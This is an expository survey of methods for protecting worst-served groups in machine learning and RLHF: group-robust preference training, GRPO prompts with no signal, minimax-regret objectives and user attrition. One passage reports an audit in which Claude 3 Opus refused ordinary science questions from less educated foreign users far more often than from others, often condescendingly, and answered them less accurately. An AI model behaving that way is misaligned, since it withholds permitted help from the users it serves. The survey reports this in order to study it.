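Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, trained Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on survey answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each prompt named the country, and the training gave more weight to countries where the model had so far made larger errors. Compared with ordinary preference training, this improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

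The two worst-served groups were apparently Egypt and Japan. Too little preference data is unlikely to be the cause, since Japan supplied 712 of the 2,539 questions, more than any other country. Both groups were already behind before preference training, and Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the base model. This suggests that the gap arose in pretraining, although preference training can still reduce it.

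The method still averages within each country, because it treats the most popular answer there as correct. Ramesh and colleagues also report that it offers no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty, and that such methods often lower the average or the best group's result. A method that protects against a change in who is asking may not protect against a change in what they ask. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* treats changes in prompts as a separate problem, since RLHF also performs worse when prompts differ greatly from those in the preference data.

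### Prompts on which every attempt fails

With checkable answers, people's disagreements no longer matter, but the model may get no signal from the prompts it finds hardest. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training method, the model attempts each prompt several times. (The method of Ramesh and colleagues has the same initials, GRPO, but is unrelated.) Each attempt i gets the score

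(rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation,

with the average and standard deviation taken over the attempts at that prompt. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

If one of eight attempts is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer scores 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the estimated update as degenerate in this case.

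For a prompt the model solves half the time, all eight attempts have the same result in less than 1% of cases. All eight fail in 85% of cases for a prompt it solves 2% of the time, and in 99.2% of cases for one it solves 0.1% of the time. If a training set has 900 prompts that the model solves half the time and 100 that it solves 0.1% of the time, one pass through the data yields mixed results, and therefore a signal, from about 893 of the easier prompts and, on average, fewer than one of the harder ones. Ray interference also begins with a weak signal for things the model rarely gets right, but here the signal is usually exactly zero.

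More attempts per prompt help, but very hard prompts still rarely give a training signal. With 64 attempts, a prompt the model solves 2% of the time gives a signal in 73% of cases, but one it solves 0.1% of the time does so in only 6%.

Harder subgroups don't always send harder prompts. The students who need the most help, for example, often ask questions that a language model can answer easily. A subgroup's prompts are hard when they are unusual for the model, such as when they are in a language that was rare in pretraining. Pretraining would then cause the initial failure, and reinforcement learning would leave it in place while improving answers for everyone else.

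*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* measured how often training batches gave no useful signal to models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. This rate strongly predicted which models would stop improving. Adding artificial rewards to batches with identical results cut the rate by 58 to 63%. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le et al. (2026) reward or penalise answers in such batches directly, without needing a contrasting answer. Their method improved accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by up to 8.61 points over Group Relative Policy Optimization.

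When every attempt is wrong, however, a penalty can steer the model away from those answers but can't identify a correct one. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a task on which the model's success rate was zero, and found that four approaches failed, including rewards for partial progress and incentives for more varied answers. Training succeeded when they mixed in easier examples of the same task.

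Another approach gives the model the beginning of a correct solution so that some of its attempts succeed. It relies on what the model learns carrying over to the full problem. *Reinforcement Learning With Hints* reports that a model trained with this method, called POPE, solved 53.1% of problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition at the first attempt, compared with 49.6% for ordinary GRPO. On a harder competition, the figures were 37.8% and 31.0%. POPE needs problems with known solutions, so before using it on an assistant that fails an unusual group of users, someone would have to write good answers for those users.

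### The same question from different users

Audits of finished assistants test whether a model answers the same question less well for some people. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The correct answer is the same for everyone, so if accuracy drops when the biography changes, the model could have done better. The percentages of science questions answered correctly were as follows.

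| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| US, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| US, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's result is the clearest case of worse service for one group. Across all the experiments, it also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a user biography. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking.

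Llama lost 12 to 23 points with every biography and did worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, so the added text probably disrupted it regardless of whom the biography described. GPT-4 showed no significant differences with these biographies, but with another set its accuracy was two to three points lower for less educated users from all three countries tested.

The size of these effects depends on the wording. In the second set, Claude answered about 80% of questions correctly for less educated Iranian users, compared with 69% in the first. The significance tests account for chance differences between questions but not between biographies. The study used only a few biographies of each type. GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies, and language models tend to exaggerate when they portray people.

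Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest two causes, but they tested neither. The training text may contain prejudice against less educated people and non-native speakers. Raters who know little about a topic may also reward answers that confirm what they already believe, which would teach the model to give users like them less accurate information. Giving the same biographies to one model before and after RLHF would show whether RLHF created, widened or reduced the gap.

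The three models date from early 2024. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested 15 models with a stored profile of the user, like those kept by assistants that remember earlier conversations. The profiles changed how the models answered tests of emotional understanding, and the change was larger for disadvantaged users in several of the better models.

Informal tests of 2026 models found that who the user appeared to be had less effect on important advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated from cues in a conversation that one user's income was $800,000 or more and another's was about $85,000, but the salaries it recommended to them differed by only 2%. When users described chest symptoms, the models always recommended medical evaluation, whatever name was on the message. Recommendations for books and travel did change with the user's apparent gender. The tests didn't measure accuracy, so they don't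 show whether newer models still answer fewer science questions correctly for a less educated user.

### Training on one kind of user and testing on another

Training the same model on different users separates the effect of training from that of pretraining. Jiang and colleagues made a similar comparison with two simulated classes, and the experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues allow one for language models. Chakraborty and colleagues trained assistants with a single reward model, using simulated raters from two groups, either in equal numbers or at a ratio of 10 to 1. They then tested each assistant on both groups' preferences. The figures show how often each assistant's answers beat the original model's.

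| Pair of groups | Majority: equal data | Majority: 10:1 | Minority: equal data | Minority: 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56.0% | 55.1% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 53.7% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.9% | 56.0% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The minority lost 7 to 8 points in every pair, while the majority changed by less than one point. At 10:1, the minority would apparently have been better off with the original model. All the assistants started from that model, so the loss comes from preference training. The size of the loss is uncertain because there were few test prompts, but it appeared in all three pairs.

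However, GPT-4 played both the raters and the judge in the simulation, and real users may be less predictable. The max-min method sorted every simulated rater into the correct group after four rounds, which would be harder with a student who wants a brief answer on most days and a full explanation the night before an exam. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) point out in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* that most tests of personalised assistants have relied on synthetic data. They collected 550 conversations with real people, and thousands of human judgments, to measure how much this matters.

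## Training for the worst-off subgroup

The max-min method for language models belongs to a wider family of methods that aim for the highest worst-group value instead of the highest average. They look for the policy π that achieves

max over π of [min over g of V(π, g)].

The inner step finds the subgroup with the lowest value under each policy. The outer step picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. The shares w(g) do not appear in the formula, so a population shift cannot change which policy is best by this standard.

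### Raising the weight of the worst group

The usual algorithm is group distributionally robust optimization. In the simplest version, which the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out, the program calculates the loss for every group, updates the model using only examples from the group with the largest loss, and repeats. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports that an earlier algorithm of this kind was sometimes unstable, and changes the weights gradually instead. The program multiplies a group's weight by

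e^(η × loss),

where η is a step size, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model to reduce the weighted loss. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

For a policy, the loss can be the negative return. The two networks from the simulated classroom can be compared on a class in which 10% are D students, the weakest type. The network trained on the typical class has the higher average reward, 1.051 against 1.035, but it earns only 0.709 from each D student, while the network trained on the half-weak class earns 1.001. The second network is therefore better under the worst-group objective, although its average reward is about 0.016 lower.

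Suppose the algorithm has only these two networks to choose from, starts with weights equal to the shares, and uses η = 1. While the first network is in use, the D students' weight grows by 46% per round relative to the others'. It rises from 10% to 14% and then to 19%. The second network has the higher weighted average once this weight passes about 15%, so the algorithm switches after two rounds. D students still have the lower value under the second network, so their weight keeps rising and the algorithm doesn't switch back.

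With real data, the algorithm has to estimate each group's value, and the lowest of several estimates tends to be too low. If ten groups of 25 people all have a true success rate of 80%, the lowest observed rate will average about 68%. The algorithm would then give extra weight to a group whose rate was low only by chance.

The method also requires a group label for every training case, though the policy doesn't need the label when it is in use. A college could label last year's slow learners from their response to tutoring, then use the trained policy on new students without labeling them. But the labels have to reflect differences in need. In the Medicaid study, separate safety thresholds for each racial group made no measurable difference to any group's estimated outcome.

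### Groups that no policy can help

If one group does badly whatever the policy does, the worst-group objective can neglect people in other groups who would benefit from help. In the ten-week course from earlier, a free week earns 1 point and a pass earns 20. Suppose the class includes students who have given up and will fail regardless. The policy can't tell students apart, and must give six sessions to everyone or to nobody.

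| Students | Return with sessions | Return without | Regret with sessions | Regret without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learners | 24 | 30 | 6 | 0 |
| Slow learners | 24 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| Given up | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

The lowest return is 4 with tutoring sessions and 10 without, so a policy trained on the worst-group objective tutors nobody, and the slow learners fail. The largest regret is 6 with sessions and 14 without, so a policy that minimises it tutors everyone.

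Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give a similar example from prediction. In one population every outcome is 0.1, and in the other each outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both. The largest average squared error is 0.29 for predicting 0.3 and 0.26 for predicting 0.6, so minimising the worst loss selects 0.6. But 0.25 of the loss in the second population is noise that no prediction can remove. Regret is the loss in a population minus the loss of the better of the two predictions there. The largest regret is 0.03 for predicting 0.3 and 0.21 for predicting 0.6, so minimising the worst regret selects 0.3.

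Minimising the largest regret can also select a worse model. In another of their examples, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two populations, a second has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4, and a third has losses of 0 and 1. Because the third model has no loss in the first population, a loss of 0.5 there counts as a regret of 0.5. Minimising the largest regret then selects the first model, even though the second model is almost as good in the first population and has less than half the loss in the second population.

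Agarwal and Zhang also prove a guarantee for learning from n cases. If no kind of case is more than B times as common in use as in training, then with high probability the largest regret exceeds the lowest attainable by at most an amount proportional to B/√n. If B doubles, the same guarantee requires four times as much data. The guarantee does not cover people who were absent from training, because no finite B allows for a share that rises from zero. Measuring regret also requires an estimate of the best attainable result in each group, which is hard to get for a rare group.

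Both worst-case objectives can produce policies that are too cautious. In the earlier example of a tutor who decides once per student and can't identify slow learners, the best policy under either objective is to help everyone, even if only one student in a million is a slow learner.

*Leave No One Undermined* (2025) offers a compromise for a planner who sees only coarse information about people. It calculates regret separately for each finer subgroup, transforms it, for example by squaring, so that large regrets count disproportionately, and averages the results over the population. In the same example, leaving a slow learner without help has a regret of 0.75, and helping anyone else has one of 0.10. Squaring these regrets lowers the share of slow learners needed to make helping everyone worthwhile from 12% to just under 2%.

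### Guarding against a limited change

Another way to limit caution is to guard only against group shares close to those in training. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) applies this idea to records of people's characteristics, treatments, outcomes and groups. The method looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage when the group shares can vary within a fixed distance of the recorded ones. It uses doubly robust methods to estimate the policy's advantage in each group. It guards against a population shift but not a response shift.

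One common distance is the chi-squared divergence. When there are two groups, and the share of one changes from p₀ to p, this is

(p − p₀)² / (p₀(1 − p₀)).

Suppose D students make up 10% of the training class. A limit of 0.01 allows their share to rise to 13%. At that share, the network trained on the typical class still has the higher average, 1.040 against 1.034, so it is still chosen. A limit of 0.04 allows 16%, where the other network has the higher average, 1.033 against 1.028. A limit of 9 allows any share and gives the worst-group objective. The limit therefore determines whether the D students are protected, and a college cannot tell from one year's records what it should be. The college could base it on how much the mix has varied between past years.

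*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that guards against a change in outcomes among people with the same record, while the mix of records stays the same. Such a change can be either a response shift or a population shift in a hidden subgroup. Most earlier methods also guard against changes in the mix of records, which is unnecessarily cautious if that mix is stable.

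Wang and colleagues' algorithm estimates each policy's average reward under the worst allowed change and chooses the policy with the highest estimate. They prove that the chosen policy's shortfall from the best available policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so four times as many records halve the shortfall. They also prove that no method can achieve a faster rate in general. But the guarantee applies to the worst-case average, so a small group can still do badly.

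A sensible worst case can be harder to define when a policy makes many decisions. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives a robust Bellman equation for processes whose transition law is a mixture. The ordinary equation uses the average value of the next state, while the robust one uses the lowest average under any allowed transition law. The set of allowed laws is specified separately for each step, so the worst law can change from one step to the next.

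The worst case can be a student who doesn't exist. Suppose some students learn only from tutoring and others only from working alone. If the allowed changes are large enough, the worst case is a student who needs to work alone in every week with a tutoring session and needs tutoring in every week without one. Every policy then looks useless, although the right policy would help each real student.

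*Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (2022) instead builds hidden groups into the problem. In the earlier example with two quizzes, where slow learners are a hidden group, a tutor who expects them to be 5% of students can guard against being wrong by preparing for a share of up to 10%. One low score is then enough to justify help, and the success rate of slow learners rises from 23.6% to 64%. If the share is in fact 5%, this lowers the average by only about 0.012 points per student.

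### Protecting people without group labels

Training can also target whoever ends up worst off, without defining groups. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2025) maximises the average outcome among the fraction α of people with the worst outcomes. This is equivalent to maximising the average outcome in the least favourable new population where no kind of person is more than 1/α times as common as in training. With α = 0.25, this covers a group growing from 10% of the training population to as much as 40% of the new one.

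They tested the method on a randomised trial of job training with 9,223 applicants, using policies that offer training based on education and previous earnings. The figures are estimated earnings over 30 months.

| Policy chosen to help | Average for the bottom quarter | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom 25% | $531 | $15,773 |
| Bottom 30% | $525 | $16,093 |
| Everyone | $453 | $16,673 |

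Fan and colleagues point out that the policy with the best average leaves the bottom quarter 14.6% worse off than the policy designed for that quarter, which lowers the overall average by only 5.4%. In dollars, however, the policy for the bottom quarter raises that quarter's average by $78 but lowers the average for the other three-quarters by about $1,200. The policy for the bottom 30% keeps $72 of the $78 gain and reduces the loss in the overall average from $900 to $580.

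Even the $78 is uncertain. In simulations of 10,000 people based on these data, the estimated earnings of the bottom quarter were on average $44 higher than the best policy could achieve. Estimates for a small fraction of the population are also less stable because they rely on fewer people. To limit losses to the majority, Fan and colleagues suggest that future work require the new policy to leave no more people below any given level of earnings than a reference policy does.

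The bottom quarter also differs from a harder subgroup. It can include people who were unlucky or whom no available policy would have helped, and its members may change with the policy.

Other methods try to infer the groups from the data. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for image and text classifiers. After some initial training, it measures how much more closely each example resembles a typical member of its own class than a member of the other class. It then splits the examples at the median of this measure and trains the model to do about equally well on both halves. The less typical half tends to contain the cases that break a misleading pattern, such as a waterbird photographed on land.

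Across three benchmarks, this method averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 83.9% for the next best method that used group labels to the same extent. But it still uses group labels in the validation set to refit the last layer and choose the final version. In one controlled comparison, inferring the groups from the model being trained instead of from a separate one raised worst-group accuracy from 69.0% to 78.9%. After refitting with labels, both versions scored between 90% and 91%, so the labelled examples apparently accounted for much of the improvement.

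The method also requires the right answer for every training example. Tutoring records don't show which action would have been best, so a program that relies only on bad outcomes may fail to distinguish slow learners from students who have given up.

### Choosing who is in the training data

Developers can also protect a group by including more of its members in training. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that unequal shares can work about as well as equal ones. The paper uses a mathematical model of a classifier with four groups to calculate the average of the group accuracies for 117,649 training mixes. Equal shares gave 92.1%, and the best tenth of the mixes all gave at least 91.8%. Some of the mixes in that top tenth were far from equal, which is useful when cases from one group are expensive to collect.

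Pan and colleagues also derive the change in group shares that should improve accuracy fastest. They tested it on artificial photographs of birds, starting from a mix for which their theory predicted a large advantage over equal shares. Repeating examples of the rarer groups until the shares were equal gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, slightly below the 37.6% without any adjustment. Repeating examples to reach the recommended mix gave 54.1%. Removing examples of the more common groups instead gave 83.7% with equal shares and 84.8% with the recommended mix. In this test, switching from repeating examples to removing them raised accuracy much more than changing the target mix did.

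These results are for classifiers, and applying the theory requires an estimate of how easily the model can distinguish the groups. The developer of a tutor trained in simulation can easily try several mixes, because the developer chooses which students to simulate. The network trained on the half-weak class served D students well. A training class with 20% or 30% D students might have been enough, but the published comparison did not include a network trained on such a class.

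### When badly served people leave

The mix of people can also change because of the policy itself. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service that developers regularly retrain on its current users. If N(g, t) is the expected number of users from group g in round t, then

N(g, t + 1) = N(g, t) × ν(L(g, t)) + b(g).

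Here L is the group's average loss, b is the number of newcomers, and ν is the proportion of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. A badly served group loses users, so it has less influence on the next model, which may then serve it even worse.

The classroom results can illustrate this. Suppose a tutoring app gains 820 A students and 180 D students each term. Half of those who pass return for the next course, and everyone who fails leaves. Each term, the app uses whichever of the two networks has the higher average reward for its current students. At first this is the network trained on the half-weak class, and D students make up a steady 17.9% of users. Then, for one term, only 80 new D students join.

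| Term | D students' share, choosing by average | D students' share, protecting the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Term with fewer D newcomers | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| One term later | 12.8% | 15.8% |
| Two terms later | 12.6% | 16.8% |
| Three terms later | 12.6% | 17.4% |

The temporary drop takes the D students' share below 15%, so the app switches to the network trained on the typical class, which fails 55% of D students. Their share then stays below 15% even after newcomers arrive at the old rate again, so the app never switches back. An app that protects the worst group keeps using the network that works better for D students, and their share recovers.

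Hashimoto and colleagues show that even an equal start can be unstable. In one example, the best value of a single setting is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. Each group's loss is the squared distance between the setting and the group's best value, and the proportion of its users who stay is e^(−loss). When the groups are the same size, the setting is 0 and serves both equally well. But a small difference in size moves the setting towards the larger group's best value, and the difference grows by about 10% in the next round.

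Their remedy needs no group labels. It minimises the worst average loss over all populations within a chi-squared distance of the current one. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the population, a distance of (1/α − 1)² guarantees that no group's average loss exceeds this worst case. In practice, training ignores losses below a cut-off and squares the excess above it. With a cut-off of 0.5, a user with a loss of 1.0 counts 25 times as much as one with a loss of 0.6.

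In a simulated classification task with two groups, accuracy under ordinary training was similar for both at first, but in most runs it fell rapidly for one group after about 300 rounds. The robust method kept accuracy at about 80%. Hashimoto and colleagues then trained text-autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using one of the systems, rate their satisfaction, and say whether they would continue to use it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user population would change.

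Among workers assigned the minority dialect, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the proportion who said they would stay from 0.70 to 0.85. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. But the researchers chose which dialect each worker used, and workers who said they would stay might not have done so. Each combination of system and dialect had only 50 workers, so a proportion of 0.70 has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

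The remedy can also give too much weight to corrupted records, which produce large losses just as records from a neglected minority do. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions, where the people with the largest losses may not belong to the groups that most need protection.

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that a fairness constraint keeps a group from leaving only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. In their model, people leave when a classifier often gets their cases wrong. Constraints that require the same cut-off, the same rate of positive decisions or the same rate of false positives in both groups can still leave one group with more errors. Under the paper's conditions, once that group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling towards a limit.

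The limit depends on the proportions who stay. If r₁ and r₂ are the long-run proportions and b₁ and b₂ the numbers of newcomers, the ratio of the first group's size to the second's approaches

(b₁ / b₂) × (1 − r₂) / (1 − r₁).

If two groups gain equal numbers of newcomers each period, but one retains 90% of its members and the other 60%, the first eventually becomes four times as large as the second. Requiring equal losses across the groups keeps their sizes in proportion to their numbers of newcomers, provided that people leave because of those losses.

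If slow learners leave the tutoring app because they fail, giving every student the same number of sessions would not keep them, but equalising pass rates would. However, the app could also equalise pass rates by failing more of the quick learners, which would not improve the worst-group value.
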